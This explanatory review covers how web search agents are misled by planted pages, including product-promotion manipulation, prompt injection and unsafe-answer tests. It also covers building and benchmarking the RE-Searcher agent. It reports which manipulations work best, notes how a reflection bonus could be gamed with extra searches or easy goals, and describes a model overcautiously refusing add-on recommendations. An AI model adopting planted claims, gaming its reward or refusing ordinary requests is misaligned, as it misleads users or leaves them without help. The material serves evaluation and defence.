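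Accuracy on clean runs was a poor guide to robustness. Tongyi and Gemini scored within five points of each other on clean xbench runs, but planted results lowered Tongyi's score by 17.3 points and Gemini's by only 3.3. Zhang and colleagues examined 100 xbench runs for each model, and planted results appeared in all of them. Tongyi opened at least one planted page in 74 of its runs, and Gemini in only two. The short summary under each result gave Gemini the neighbouring answer, but Gemini rarely followed it up.

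### Why count a specific wrong answer

Accuracy can fall for reasons other than misdirection. Some answers change from run to run. In this experiment, planted results could also push useful pages out of the top ten, and the software re-ranked the results only when it added planted ones. Either change to the results could make an agent less accurate even if it misread nothing, but neither explains why it would give the one wrong answer that the planted pages support.

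Planted pages can also harm some answers and help others, leaving accuracy unchanged. In a side test on 100 GAIA questions, with the planted pages written as ordinary prose, Tongyi's accuracy was 60% both with and without them. With the pages, Tongyi gave the neighbouring answer to 19 questions, including eight that it had answered correctly in the clean run. Since accuracy stayed the same, at least eight other answers must have gone from wrong to right.

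Planted pages helped most clearly for Gemini on BrowseComp-Plus, where accuracy rose from 43.0% to 52.3%, with a confidence interval for the gain of 1.7 to 17.0 points. One question described a video game company through obscure clues and asked for the protagonist of a game it had adapted for an early console. In the clean run, Gemini picked the wrong company. The planted page answered a neighbouring question by naming the game, *Venture*, and Gemini then looked up its protagonist and answered correctly. BrowseComp-Plus questions often depend on an unstated name that the agent has to work out, and a true page about a neighbouring question can reveal that name. Such hints may have masked some of the harm in the other rows.

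Measuring adoption also misses some misdirection. One question asked for a chemical's identification number in the PubChem database, and the planted page gave a molecular weight of 325.8. Tongyi recognised that this was a weight, but searched for a compound with that weight and returned the wrong compound's number. The page misled the search, but the answer doesn't count as adoption. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) counts such answers separately. When small models answered from false passages, 59.6% of their answers were the planted one and 36.2% were some other wrong answer. Testers should report both kinds of wrong answer.

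#### Splitting adoption by the clean result

Accuracy doesn't capture harm on questions the agent already gets wrong. On xbench, Tongyi adopted the neighbouring answer in 27.0% of runs. About 14 of those 27 percentage points came from questions it had answered correctly in the clean run, and only these could lower its accuracy. The other 13 or so came from questions it had got wrong. In nine of the twelve rows, agents adopted the neighbouring answer more often on questions they had got wrong in the clean run, which suggests that agents are easier to misdirect when they have no good answer.

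The two groups also need different baselines. A neighbouring answer is often a natural mistake. An agent that miscounts Sosa's albums could answer two without seeing any planted page. Zhang and colleagues don't report how often the clean runs gave the neighbouring answer, so some of the adoption among clean-wrong questions may be errors that the agent was already making. Among clean-right questions, the agent must at least have changed its answer. A tester can settle this by scoring the clean runs against both answers and subtracting:

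excess adoption = share giving the neighbouring answer with planted pages − share giving it in clean runs

### Repetition, timing and format

Repeating one neighbouring answer may do more harm than presenting several different ones. In another side test, Tongyi saw ten planted results that either all gave the same answer or came from several rewrites of the question with different answers. The published shares imply that it answered about 72% of these questions correctly in clean runs. With one repeated answer, accuracy fell to 49.5% and adoption was 20.2%. With several answers, accuracy was practically unchanged at 73.0% and adoption was 15.0%. The agent may take ten matching results as confirmation, whereas conflicting results may make it notice how the questions differ.

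Timing and format had smaller effects. Tongyi adopted the neighbouring answer in 9 of 100 runs when the evidence appeared early, 10 when it appeared midway and 15 when it appeared late. On GAIA, a record with a labelled answer field produced 23% adoption, compared with 19% for ordinary prose. Both differences are in the expected direction, because late evidence leaves less time to check and a labelled answer is easy to copy. But with 100 runs per condition, either difference could be due to chance.

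Searching further may help a model more when it has found true evidence for the wrong question than when it has found false evidence. *MisleadQA* (2026) gave six open models, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, a single claim supporting a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. The claim was either true but outside the question's scope, or within its scope but false. Both kinds misled the models, but the false claims did so more often. Adding the correct evidence almost eliminated the effect of the true claims but not that of the false ones. The models didn't search, and every claim stated its scope explicitly, so the result may not apply to agents reading long web pages.

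### Pages that promote a planted claim

Evidence for a nearby question can mislead an agent by accident, but a company that wants an agent to recommend its product has a reason to mislead it on purpose. The harm then comes from the recommendation. Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) built a test called SearchGEO in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* to measure how often an agent endorses a planted claim. The test has 44 requests for advice on health, finance, law and consumer technology. For each request, the researchers invented a product or service and wrote pages promoting it.

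Each of 13 models handled every request seven times, once with clean results and six times with manipulated ones, for a total of 308 cases per model. The success rates cover only the 264 manipulated cases. A case counts as a success if the final answer recommends the planted product or service, even with a caveat such as "consult a professional".

The rates ranged from 0.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.4% for Gemini 3 Flash and averaged 13.4%. Because the planted brands were fictional, an agent was very unlikely to recommend one by chance, and none of the 572 clean runs did. SearchGEO therefore has a zero baseline for adoption, which the lazy-grounding test lacks.

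The 0.0% still doesn't prove that Claude Sonnet 4.6 is immune. With no successes in *n* independent cases, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval is about 3/*n*, which would be 1.1% for 264 cases. But these cases are six versions of the same 44 requests, so they aren't fully independent. Counting only the 44 requests gives 6.8%, and the true limit lies somewhere between those two figures.

Some kinds of manipulation worked much more often than others. Text hidden from human readers, and summaries that didn't match their pages, succeeded in at most 2.4% of cases on average. A source with false signs of authority succeeded in 14.2%, several sources that appeared to agree independently in 24.8%, and sources that cited one another in 37.2%. In a follow-up with Gemini 3 Flash, copies of one source did no more harm than the source alone, but adding different sources that agreed did more harm.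 Position in the list made no clear difference. An agent that only counts agreeing sources is therefore easy to fool. It also needs to know whether those sources are independent.

#### Effects on answers that did not endorse the claim

Manipulated pages can shift an answer towards a planted claim without making it endorse the claim. Chen and colleagues had a language model score how far each answer had moved from a reference answer towards the planted claim, on a scale from 0 to 1, and subtracted the score of the same model's clean answer. Among answers that didn't endorse the claim, 15.0% had moved by at least 0.3 when the sources cited one another. The share was about 2.6% for the hidden-text manipulations, which hardly ever succeeded, so it roughly indicates how often such shifts happen by chance.

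Manipulation can also have a low success rate because a model rejects too much. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini recommend add-ons for OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, in ten high-stakes tasks. With clean search results, GPT-5.4-mini gave useful answers in all ten tasks. Claude gave none, and in eight tasks it said that OpenClaw or a suitable add-on didn't exist or wasn't safe. With manipulated results, Claude never recommended the fabricated add-on, while GPT-5.4-mini recommended it every time, even though manipulation had succeeded against it only 0.8% of the time in the main test. Testers need to score usefulness with clean results as well as resistance to manipulation.

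The study also suggests that a misled model is poor at checking its own work. For the consumer technology requests, each model rated the credibility of its own answers from 0 to 1. The models gave the 189 answers that endorsed the planted product an average of 0.61, while GPT-5.4-mini, rating the same answers without knowing which had gone wrong, gave them 0.30. On the other answers, the two ratings were close (0.80 and 0.75). These ratings measure only how credible an answer looks.

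#### The surrounding software

Chen and colleagues ran three of the models again inside OpenClaw instead of their own simple search loop.

| Model | All manipulations, simple loop to OpenClaw | False authority only, simple loop to OpenClaw |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 31.4% to 34.1% | 27.3% to 59.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 20.1% to 12.9% | 22.7% to 11.4% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 17.4% to 13.6% | 25.0% to 15.9% |

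The same software made two models more resistant and the third much more vulnerable to false authority. Gemini's overall rise of 2.7 points is only seven cases and could be chance, since each case ran once. Its rise on false authority, 14 cases out of 44, is much less likely to be chance. The researchers didn't isolate which part of OpenClaw was responsible.

The agents also had to be told to search. Without that instruction, Gemini searched in 29% of cases under OpenClaw and MiniMax in only 0.3%, so MiniMax would have looked almost perfectly robust.

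### Pages that lead to unsafe answers

*SAFESEARCH* (Dong, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of harms. Its 300 cases are split equally among product promotion, biased answers, harmful instructions, misinformation and prompt injection (text placed on a page to give the agent orders). The user's question is innocent in every case. The software adds one unreliable page after five real Google results, and a language model compares the agent's answer with a checklist for that harm. In 200 sampled answers, the model's verdicts matched those of two human reviewers 96% and 98% of the time.

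The study covered 17 models and three agent designs, though only five models ran in the last design.

- The fixed workflow searches once, using the user's exact question.
- The tool-calling agent decides what to search for, up to three times.
- The deep-research agent splits the question into parts, searches for each, and decides whether it needs another round.

GPT-4.1-mini gave unsafe answers 90.5% of the time in the fixed workflow, 77.8% with tool calling and 57.4% with deep research. Without the planted page, the average rate across all set-ups was 0.81%, so the page caused nearly all of the unsafe answers.

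However, deep research was not safer for every model. GPT-5-mini gave unsafe answers in 4.9% of runs with tool calling and 16.1% with deep research. For GPT-4.1-mini, much of the difference came from how many searches the agent made. The tool-calling agent gave unsafe answers in about 75% of runs when it was free to stop early. When Dong and colleagues forced it to make all three searches, the rate fell to 50%, and to 37% with nine searches. Both rates were lower than those for deep research with the same number of searches (59% and 46%).

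Extra searches probably helped so much because the planted page appeared only in the first search and every later search returned ordinary results. When the researchers moved the page to the last of three searches, it misled the agent more often. In the lazy-grounding test, planted pages could turn up in every search, so searching again would dilute them less.

Some evidence suggests that unreliable pages are common in search results even when no one has planted them. Dong and colleagues collected 8,933 Google results for 1,000 plausible queries, and GPT-4.1 flagged 4.3% as probable content farms, sites that mass-produce shallow articles to attract search traffic. In a separate check, giving a small model access to search changed its yes-or-no answers to 46 of 1,000 health questions, mostly towards accepting risky treatments. But the comparison doesn't show how often the model's answers change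 when it is asked again under the same conditions, so some of the 46 changes may be ordinary variation.

### Why the percentages cannot be ranked together

| | Lazy grounding | SearchGEO | SafeSearch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What counts as a failure | The final answer is the neighbouring one | The answer recommends the planted product or service | The answer meets the checklist for a harm |
| Which cases | All rewrites that passed the checks | All 264 manipulated cases | Only cases that had misled a baseline agent |
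| Planted results | Up to ten of the ten returned, in any search | One to three of the ten, always in the first search | One, added to five real results, in the first search |
| Rate without planted pages | Not reported | 0% | 0.81% on average |

An agent can resist one kind of harm and still produce another, whether that is a wrong answer about an album count, a recommendation for an invented supplement or a set of dangerous instructions. Gemini 3 Flash was the most robust of three models in the lazy-grounding test, with an average adoption rate of about 9%, but the most vulnerable of 13 in SearchGEO. GPT-5-mini adopted the neighbouring answer in about 22% of runs but gave unsafe answers in only 4.9% of SafeSearch runs with tool calling.

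The choice of cases also changes the percentages. Dong and colleagues kept a case only if its page misled Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and the model behaved safely without the page. They used 300 cases from about 2,600 candidates. This filter removes cases that could never work, but it raises the pages' success rate against any model with similar weaknesses. Their results on 135 advertising cases, sorted by difficulty, show how much selection matters. At medium reasoning effort, GPT-5-mini gave unsafe answers in 30.9% of runs on cases that had misled it at minimal effort, but in only 6.2% of runs on cases that had misled Qwen3-8B alone.

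None of these rates is the chance that a user will get a bad answer, because each test makes sure that planted pages are available. That chance also depends on how often such pages reach the agent in ordinary use:

chance of harm = chance that the agent meets such a page × chance that the page misleads it

If a manipulated page appeared in one of every 100 tasks (an invented figure) and misled the agent 31.4% of the time, the agent would endorse it in about 0.3% of tasks. An agent that is misled less often could still do more harm if its search tool returned manipulated pages more often. Testers should therefore compare agents on the same cases with the same planted results, and record how often each agent sees those results and opens the pages.

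## Building an agent that states a search goal and checks the results

RE-Searcher adds two written steps to the ordinary search loop. Before each search, the model writes a search goal, which states what the search should find. After reading the results, it writes a reflection, which states whether they meet that goal. Fu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters to do this. Their paper gives enough detail to rebuild most of the agent, but the printed algorithm never stops and the printed reward formula seems to contain an error, so a rebuild has to fix both.

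### The output format

The prompt requires the model to enclose each part of its output in a pair of tags so that the surrounding software can tell the parts apart.

| Part | Who writes it | What it contains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reasoning | The model | An analysis of the question and any new results, before every action |
| Search | The model | A query and a goal, each in its own tags |
| Results | The software | Text from the search tool |
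| Reflection | The model | "True" if the results meet the goal, "False" if the search needs refining |
| Answer | The model | The final answer |

The search tool receives only the query, which should contain words likely to appear on a useful page. The goal stays in the context for the model to read afterwards, so it can be a full sentence that keeps every condition from the user's question. For the query *Alan Turing doctorate university*, a good goal would be "Find the university that awarded Alan Turing his doctorate".

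A one-word reflection is easy to score in training, but it can't indicate that results meet only part of a goal. If a goal asks for both the university and its founding date, a page that gives only the university gets "False", even though it provides half of what the agent needs. Each goal should therefore ask for one fact.

### The algorithm on a two-step question

The algorithm keeps a list of pending goals and a list of completed ones.

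1. Put the user question in the context, write a first goal and add it to the pending list.
2. Take a goal from the pending list and write a query for it, using everything in the context.
3. Send the query to the search tool and add the results to the context.
4. Compare the results with the goal and write the reflection.
5. If the reflection is "False", keep the goal and go back to write a new query. If it is "True", move the goal to the completed list, write a new goal and add that to the pending list.
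6. When the pending list is empty, write the answer from the whole context.

Here is an invented run on the question "When was the university founded where Alan Turing took his doctorate?", with a poor first query.

| Goal | Query | Results | Reflection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Find the university that awarded Turing his doctorate | *Alan Turing university* | Pages on his first degree at Cambridge and his work at Manchester | False |
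| The same | *Alan Turing doctorate university* | A page on his doctorate at Princeton | True |
| Find the year Princeton was founded | *Princeton University founded* | A page that gives 1746 | True |

The agent then answers 1746. In the earlier example, the same first query led an agent without a stated goal to Cambridge's founding date. This agent's goal still contains the word *doctorate*, which the query left out, so the mismatch is easy to see. Fu and colleagues show a similar recovery in a real run. The search tool returned text about a novel with the same title as the thing the agent was looking for, so the agent changed one keyword and got the right page.

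Followed literally, the algorithm would never reach the answer, because it adds a new goal every time it completes one and the pending list never empties. The paper's description of the method is more sensible, since the model answers once it has all the information it needs. A rebuild should let the model add a goal only when information is still missing.

The algorithm also sets no limit on searches, so if the collection doesn't contain the fact, every reflection is "False" and the agent keeps rewriting its query forever. The prompt does set a limit of five searches, and the training software allowed at most 11 action steps. These numbers agree if each search, each reflection and the answer count as one step (5 + 5 + 1), but that way of counting is a guess.

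The model may ignore a limit stated in the prompt, so the software should enforce it too. *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) includes a loop that does this. It counts the model's turns and stops when they reach a fixed budget. If a turn contains neither a query nor an answer, the software inserts a line telling the model to rethink, and the turn still counts. A run may use up its budget without producing an answer, so the developer should also decide whether to ask the model for one when that happens.

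The prompt also lets the model change its goal after a failed search, by searching again with "refined goals/queries", whereas the algorithm keeps each goal until the results meet it. Sometimes the goal should change because it was badly worded, but the model could also replace a hard goal with one that the results already meet. Software can prevent this by copying the old goal into the next search after every "False".

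### Training on demonstrations

Training had two stages. In the first, Fu and colleagues built an agent on GPT-4o that followed the format and recorded about 1,000 of its runs, including the reasoning, searches, reflections and answers. They then fine-tuned the Qwen2.5 models on these runs for two passes, with a learning rate of 10⁻⁵.

This stage mainly teaches the format. The second stage uses reinforcement learning, which can only strengthen behaviour the model already shows some of the time, so a model that never writes a valid search can't learn from searching. Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2025) ran into this problem in *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents*. They trained a reasoning-specialised 7-billion-parameter model without demonstrations, and it struggled to start searching in the right format. With the same learning method as RE-Searcher,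 its training collapsed and it averaged 10% across seven question sets, while a general-purpose model of the same size reached 42%.

### Group relative policy optimisation

The second stage used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that compares several attempts at the same question. Each training step had four parts:

1. The current model attempted 64 questions eight times each, which gave 512 trajectories. The questions came from HotpotQA and Natural Questions, a set of real queries typed into Google.
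2. A reward function scored every trajectory.
3. The software compared each trajectory's reward with the other seven for the same question.
4. It adjusted the model to make the better trajectories more likely and the worse ones less likely.

The comparison in the third part gives each trajectory an advantage. Fu and colleagues describe it only as based on relative rewards, but *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the paper on a well-known reasoning model trained with GRPO, gives the usual formula. For trajectory *i* with reward *r*ᵢ,

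*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose for now that a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. If four of the eight attempts are right, the right ones get an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1. If seven are right, each gets +0.38 and the wrong one gets −2.65. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

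The method then adjusts the model to increase this objective:

E[ (1/*G*) Σᵢ min(*u*ᵢ*A*ᵢ, clip(*u*ᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)*A*ᵢ) − β × KL ]

Here *G* is the number of attempts per question (eight), and E is the average over questions. The ratio *u*ᵢ is the probability of trajectory *i* under the model being trained, divided by its probability under the model that produced it. The ratio starts at 1, and the objective increases when the ratio rises for a trajectory with a positive advantage or falls for one with a negative advantage.

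The clip function stops this from going too far in one step. Fu and colleagues set ε to 0.2, so raising the ratio of a good trajectory above 1.2 or lowering that of a bad one below 0.8 doesn't improve the objective any further. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the model has drifted from a fixed reference model, and the penalty on it is light (β = 0.001).

#### Leaving out the retrieved text

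A trajectory contains text the model wrote and text the search tool returned. Without a correction, GRPO would also train the model to make the pages in successful runs more likely, as if it had written them. Fu and colleagues therefore masked the retrieved text, so its tokens stay in the context but don't count in the loss. Jin and colleagues did the same in Search-R1 and also left the retrieved tokens out of the KL penalty.

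The objective above treats each trajectory as a unit, so it doesn't show where the mask goes. The version printed for Search-R1 does. It computes a separate ratio for every token *t* and averages over the *n*ᵢ tokens that the model wrote:

(1/*G*) Σᵢ (1/*n*ᵢ) Σₜ min(*u*ᵢₜ*A*ᵢ, clip(*u*ᵢₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)*A*ᵢ)

This form is safer to build because the ratio for a whole trajectory is the product of its tokens' ratios, so small changes quickly add up to a large one. If each of 500 tokens became 0.1% more likely, the trajectory's ratio would rise to about 1.65, far past the clipping limit.

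#### Known biases

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) points out that averaging over tokens spreads the penalty for a wrong answer over the length of the output. Each token in a wrong 1,000-token trajectory carries half the penalty of a token in a wrong 500-token trajectory, so the model learns to make its wrong answers longer. In a search agent, a longer trajectory often means more searches.

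Liu and colleagues also object to dividing by the standard deviation, because this gives extra weight to questions the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that with rewards of 0 and 1, a question's total push on the model after the division is proportional to its group's standard deviation. That is 0.50 for a four–four split and 0.33 for a seven–one split, so the even split still pushes harder if other things are equal. Without the division, the figures would be 0.25 and 0.11. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, therefore exaggerates when it claims that the formula "nearly whispers" about evenly split questions.

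Dropping the division therefore gives more weight to the evenly split questions. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes, it also makes hard questions with one or two right attempts count for less, even though those attempts may be worth learning from.

### The reward for answers and format

Fu and colleagues first combine the answer and the format into one score. EM is the exact-match score, and FM is the result of a check on whether the trajectory follows the format. As printed, the score is

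1 − 0.2 × FM, if EM = 1

0.2 × FM, if EM = 0

Neither reading of FM gives a sensible reward for both right and wrong answers. If FM is 1 when the format is correct, which is the natural reading, a right answer loses 0.2 for following the format, while a wrong answer gains 0.2. If FM is 1 when the format is broken, the reward makes sense for right answers, but a wrong answer gains 0.2 for breaking the format.

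| Answer | Format | As printed, FM = 1 means correct format | As printed, FM = 1 means broken format | Search-R1 authors' later formula, with λ = 0.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right | Correct | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Right | Broken | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Wrong | Correct | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Wrong | Broken | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

Fu and colleagues almost certainly intended the last column. They write that the term should encourage the format and that they follow Search-R1. In the original Search-R1 paper, which they cite, Jin and colleagues say they used no format reward and left it for future work. The formula appears in a later study by Jin and colleagues, where the four cases earn 1, 1 − λ, λ and 0. A rebuild can get the same values by changing the first line of the printed formula to 1 − 0.2 × (1 − FM).

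If λ were above 0.5, a well-formatted wrong answer would earn more reward than a badly formatted right one. Jin and colleagues tried values from 0.2 to 0.8 and found that a small λ did little, while a large one led the model to optimize for format over correct answers. They settled on 0.2 for their 3- and 14-billion-parameter models and 0.4 for their 7-billion-parameter model. RE-Searcher uses 0.2 for both of its model sizes.

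The format reward helped most with base models, which have learned only to continue text. With GRPO, it raised the average score of the 3-billion-parameter base model from 31.2% to 38.2%. It lowered the average for the versions already trained to follow instructions, from 33.6% to 31.9% at 3 billion parameters and from 39.6% to 37.8% at 7 billion. RE-Searcher starts from these instruction-following versions and also uses GRPO, so the format reward may not be helping it much, although its format has more parts to get wrong.

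Jin and colleagues also publish the code of their format check, which is a good starting point. It counts opening and closing tags and checks that the parts come in the right order, with no stray text between them. For RE-Searcher, the order would be reasoning, search, results, reasoning, reflection, more reasoning, and then either another search or the answer. This check accepts anything inside the tags, even an empty goal, so a developer should add a test for empty goals.

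### The reward for reflections

During training, GPT-4o-mini judged every reflection. It received the search goal, the search results and the model's "True" or "False", and decided whether that verdict was correct. Each sound reflection added 0.1 to the reward:

total reward = answer and format score + 0.1 × number of sound reflections

Each training step could take 2,560 calls to the judge, since it has 512 trajectories with up to five searches in each. The finished agent doesn't need the judge because it reflects on its own.

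On the intended reading of the format score, the totals for some well-formatted runs are:

| Run | Answer and format | Reflections | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right answer, one sound reflection | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Right answer, three sound reflections | 1.0 | 0.3 | 1.3 |
| Wrong answer, five sound reflections | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 |

The model gets the same reward for an accurate "False" as for an accurate "True". This is a good feature, because rewarding only "True" would train the model to claim success.

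#### Extra searches and easy goals

The sum also appears to reward unnecessary searches. This is an inference from the formula, since Fu and colleagues don't measure it. In the Turing example, the run with the poor first query had three sound reflections and would earn 1.3. A run that started with the better query would need only two searches and would earn 1.2. GRPO compares attempts at the same question, so it would favour the run with the poor first query.

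A right answer is worth 0.8 more than a wrong one, and an extra search with a sound reflection is worth 0.1. Such a search therefore raises the expected score unless it lowers the chance of a right answer by at least 12.5 percentage points (0.1 / 0.8).

The effect could be strongest on questions the agent never gets right. Suppose all eight attempts give wrong but well-formatted answers. Six make one search and get a reward of 0.3 each, and two make five searches and get 0.7 each. If only right answers were rewarded, the model would learn nothing from this group. With these rewards, the mean is 0.4 and the standard deviation is 0.17, so the two long runs get an advantage of +1.73 and the short ones −0.58. The rewards differ little, but dividing by the standard deviation magnifies the difference and strongly encourages more searches.

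That push may do some good, because an agent that fails on a hard question often should have searched more. The five-search limit also keeps the reward for any right answer in the correct format above the reward for a wrong one, at least 1.0 compared with at most 0.7. If the software allowed ten searches, a wrong answer with ten sound reflections would earn 1.2, more than a right answer with one, which is another reason to enforce the limit in software.

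The model could also earn the bonus by setting goals that are easy to judge. Almost any page about Turing meets the goal "Find information about Alan Turing", so "True" is a safe verdict. It is much harder to judge whether a page establishes which university awarded his doctorate, yet both reflections earn 0.1. A rising reflection score during training could therefore mean better judgement or easier goals. *DeepSeek-R1* avoided using neural networks to score reasoning tasks for a related reason, which is that models had learned to exploit such scores during large-scale training.

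Developers can check for both problems by saving the agent's goals throughout training and plotting the number of searches per question. If the number rises and accuracy doesn't, the bonus is probably the cause. One remedy is to replace the sum with an average, such as 0.1 × the share of reflections that were sound. The agent would then get no extra reward just for searching more, but it would still be rewarded for setting easy goals.

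Jin and colleagues tested a different reward for intermediate steps. A well-formatted run with a wrong answer earned a bonus if the retrieved text contained the right answer. Each run could earn this bonus only once, however many searches it made. The bonus didn't consistently improve results, and larger bonuses made them worse. The researchers suggest that the reward for the final answer already teaches the model to write good queries. RE-Searcher's bonus is for judging the results rather than finding the right ones, so it may add something that this one didn't. The next section examines whether it does.

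#### One advantage for the whole run

The bonus depends on individual reflections, but GRPO as used here gives the whole trajectory a single advantage. In the Turing run, the poor first query, the accurate "False" and the better second query would all become more likely. The model can learn which parts helped only from many trajectories with different combinations of them.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a version of GRPO that scores each step and gives it credit only for later rewards. A query then wouldn't get credit for earlier reflections. But the poor first query would still get credit for the reflection on its results and for every later reward, so the agent would still have an incentive to search more.

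### What a goal check can and cannot catch

A reflection compares the search results with the goal. It doesn't check whether the user question requires that goal or whether the results are accurate, and both must also be true for the agent to answer correctly without luck or help from memory.

| What happens in the Turing example | Verdict the judge should accept | Effect on the answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
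| The goal asks where he took his doctorate, and the results cover only his first degree | False | The agent can search again and get it right |
| The goal is the same, and a false page gives Manchester | True | Wrong |
| The goal asks only which university he attended, and the results give Cambridge | True | Wrong |
| The results meet both goals, but the model copies the wrong year into its answer | True | Wrong |

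In the last three rows, the reflection is sound by the standard used in training and would earn the bonus.

The check is well suited to damaged queries because the goal keeps the words the query has lost. It is also well suited to irrelevant pages, since they can't meet the goal.

A false page written to answer the question directly will often meet the goal better than an accurate page that mentions the fact in passing. An agent that rewrites its query until something meets the goal may pass over vague but accurate pages and stop at a direct but false one. Yang, Zeng and Li found that planted copies of a false claim misled agents mainly by ending the search early, and a "True" reflection gives the agent a reason to stop. GPT-4o-mini might sometimes recognise a false claim from its own training, but its task was to judge whether the verdict fitted the goal.

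A more precise goal makes it easier for the check to catch evidence that is true but answers a slightly different question. For example, suppose the user asks how many studio albums Mercedes Sosa published from 2000 to 2009. If the goal includes those years, a page that counts albums from 2001 to 2009 doesn't meet it, and the agent can write "False". The same page would seem to meet a vaguer goal, such as "Find how many albums Sosa published in the 2000s". The agent can avoid this by copying dates, names and other conditions word for word from the user's question into the goal.

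The training doesn't directly reward that precision. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, doesn't receive the user question, so it can't check whether a goal has left something out. The model that wrote the goal also writes the reflection, so if it misread the question, the same mistake will probably affect both. The final answer puts some pressure on the model to write better goals, because poor goals tend to lead to wrong answers, but a wrong answer doesn't show which goal was at fault. A simple addition would be to show the judge the user question and ask whether the goal serves it.

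Even a perfect reflection won't correct a wrong goal or an inaccurate result that meets the goal. Suppose that 95% of goals are right and 95% of the results that meet a goal are accurate (both figures are invented). If errors are independent, the agent will correctly answer a question that needs two goals about 81% of the time (0.95⁴).

A goal that the agent can't meet causes a different problem. After five accurate "False" reflections, the agent has good evidence that it doesn't know the answer, and the most useful response would be to say so. The format has no separate action for abstaining. The model could write "I don't know" as its answer, but as in Search-R1's training, that would score the same as a wrong guess, here 0.2. A guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.28 on average, so the training teaches the agent to recognise a failed search but rewards it for guessing anyway.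 A developer who wants the agent to abstain also has to change the reward, for example by penalising wrong answers, as Yang, Zeng and Li did.

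## Judging whether goals and checks made the agent more robust

Fu and colleagues claim that RE-Searcher answers more questions correctly than earlier search agents and is more robust. Their evidence is stronger for robustness than for accuracy, but no experiment in the paper isolates the effect of stating goals and checking results.

### Accuracy on seven question sets

Fu and colleagues scored the agents by exact match. The 7-billion-parameter RE-Searcher averaged 44.9%, versus 43.1% for the best earlier agent of that size, a version of Search-R1. The 3-billion-parameter RE-Searcher averaged 40.5%, versus 39.1% for O²-Searcher, an earlier agent from some of the same researchers.

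The table gives results for the larger models. The set sizes come from *Search-E1*, in which Liang, Ma and Chen (2026) trained agents on the same kind of questions. Questions in the first three sets mostly need one search, and those in the other four need several.

| Question set | Questions | RE-Searcher | Search-R1 | Best earlier agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Natural Questions | 3,610 | 45.3% | 48.0% | 48.0% |
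| TriviaQA | 11,313 | 63.8% | 63.8% | 66.4% |
| PopQA | 14,267 | 45.4% | 45.7% | 60.4% |
| HotpotQA | 7,405 | 43.7% | 43.3% | 43.3% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 12,576 | 47.3% | 38.2% | 41.4% |
| MuSiQue | 2,417 | 19.4% | 19.6% | 19.6% |
| Bamboogle | 125 | 49.6% | 43.2% | 43.2% |

RE-Searcher scores highest on HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and Bamboogle. Fu and colleagues write that it also scores highest on Natural Questions, but in their table Search-R1 scores 2.7 points higher on that benchmark.

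The overall average gives each set equal weight, so Bamboogle's 125 questions count as much as the 12,576 in 2WikiMultiHopQA. RE-Searcher leads Search-R1 by 6.4 points on Bamboogle, or eight questions. Without that set, its average lead falls from 1.8 points to about 1. The smaller RE-Searcher model also leads O²-Searcher by eight questions on Bamboogle, and without that set its average lead falls from 1.4 points to about half a point.

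The result on 2WikiMultiHopQA is much more reliable, because a lead of 9.1 points on that many questions is far too large to be sampling error. But RE-Searcher's remaining average lead comes entirely from this set. On the other five, it averages 43.5%, slightly behind Search-R1's 44.1%.

#### Which Search-R1, and how well trained

RE-Searcher started from models that already followed instructions, while the Search-R1 in the table started from a base model. The version of Search-R1 that started from the same instruction-following model averaged only 38.5%, which would make RE-Searcher's lead 6.4 points. But both Search-R1 figures come from agents trained with PPO, an older reinforcement learning method than the GRPO that RE-Searcher used. Liang and colleagues list the GRPO results from the Search-R1 paper as well:

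| Search-R1, 7 billion parameters | Trained with PPO | Trained with GRPO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From the base model | 43.1% | 35.0% |
| From the instruction-following model | 38.5% | 39.6% |

The lead is 5.3 points when both the starting model and the training method are matched, but a plain agent can also gain a lot from being trained differently, which weakens the evidence for goals and reflections. Liang and colleagues used GRPO to train their own agent from the same instruction-following models, without stated goals, reflections or demonstrations, and with exact match as the only reward. After 200 training steps, it averaged the same as RE-Searcher at 7 billion parameters and a point more at 3 billion.

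| Models and questions | RE-Searcher | Plain GRPO agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7 billion, three single-search sets | 51.5% | 53.6% |
| 7 billion, four multi-search sets | 40.0% | 38.4% |
| 7 billion, all seven sets | 44.9% | 44.9% |
| 3 billion, three single-search sets | 47.8% | 50.3% |
| 3 billion, four multi-search sets | 35.0% | 34.9% |
| 3 billion, all seven sets | 40.5% | 41.5% |

The two teams trained on the same two question sets, but their experiments differed in other ways. For example, Liang and colleagues allowed four searches instead of five and used larger batches. The table shows that a plain agent can reach RE-Searcher's average without goals and reflections, so RE-Searcher's lead over Search-R1 is weak evidence that goals and reflections caused the improvement. Because the experiments weren't matched, the table doesn't show that they are useless.

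The larger RE-Searcher may still have an advantage on questions that need several searches. A goal should help most on these questions, since they give an agent more chances to lose track of what it is looking for. RE-Searcher beats the plain agent by 5.7 points on 2WikiMultiHopQA (47.3% against 41.6%), the same set on which it beats Search-R1. On the other three multi-search sets, RE-Searcher and the plain agent are within 1.5 points of each other.

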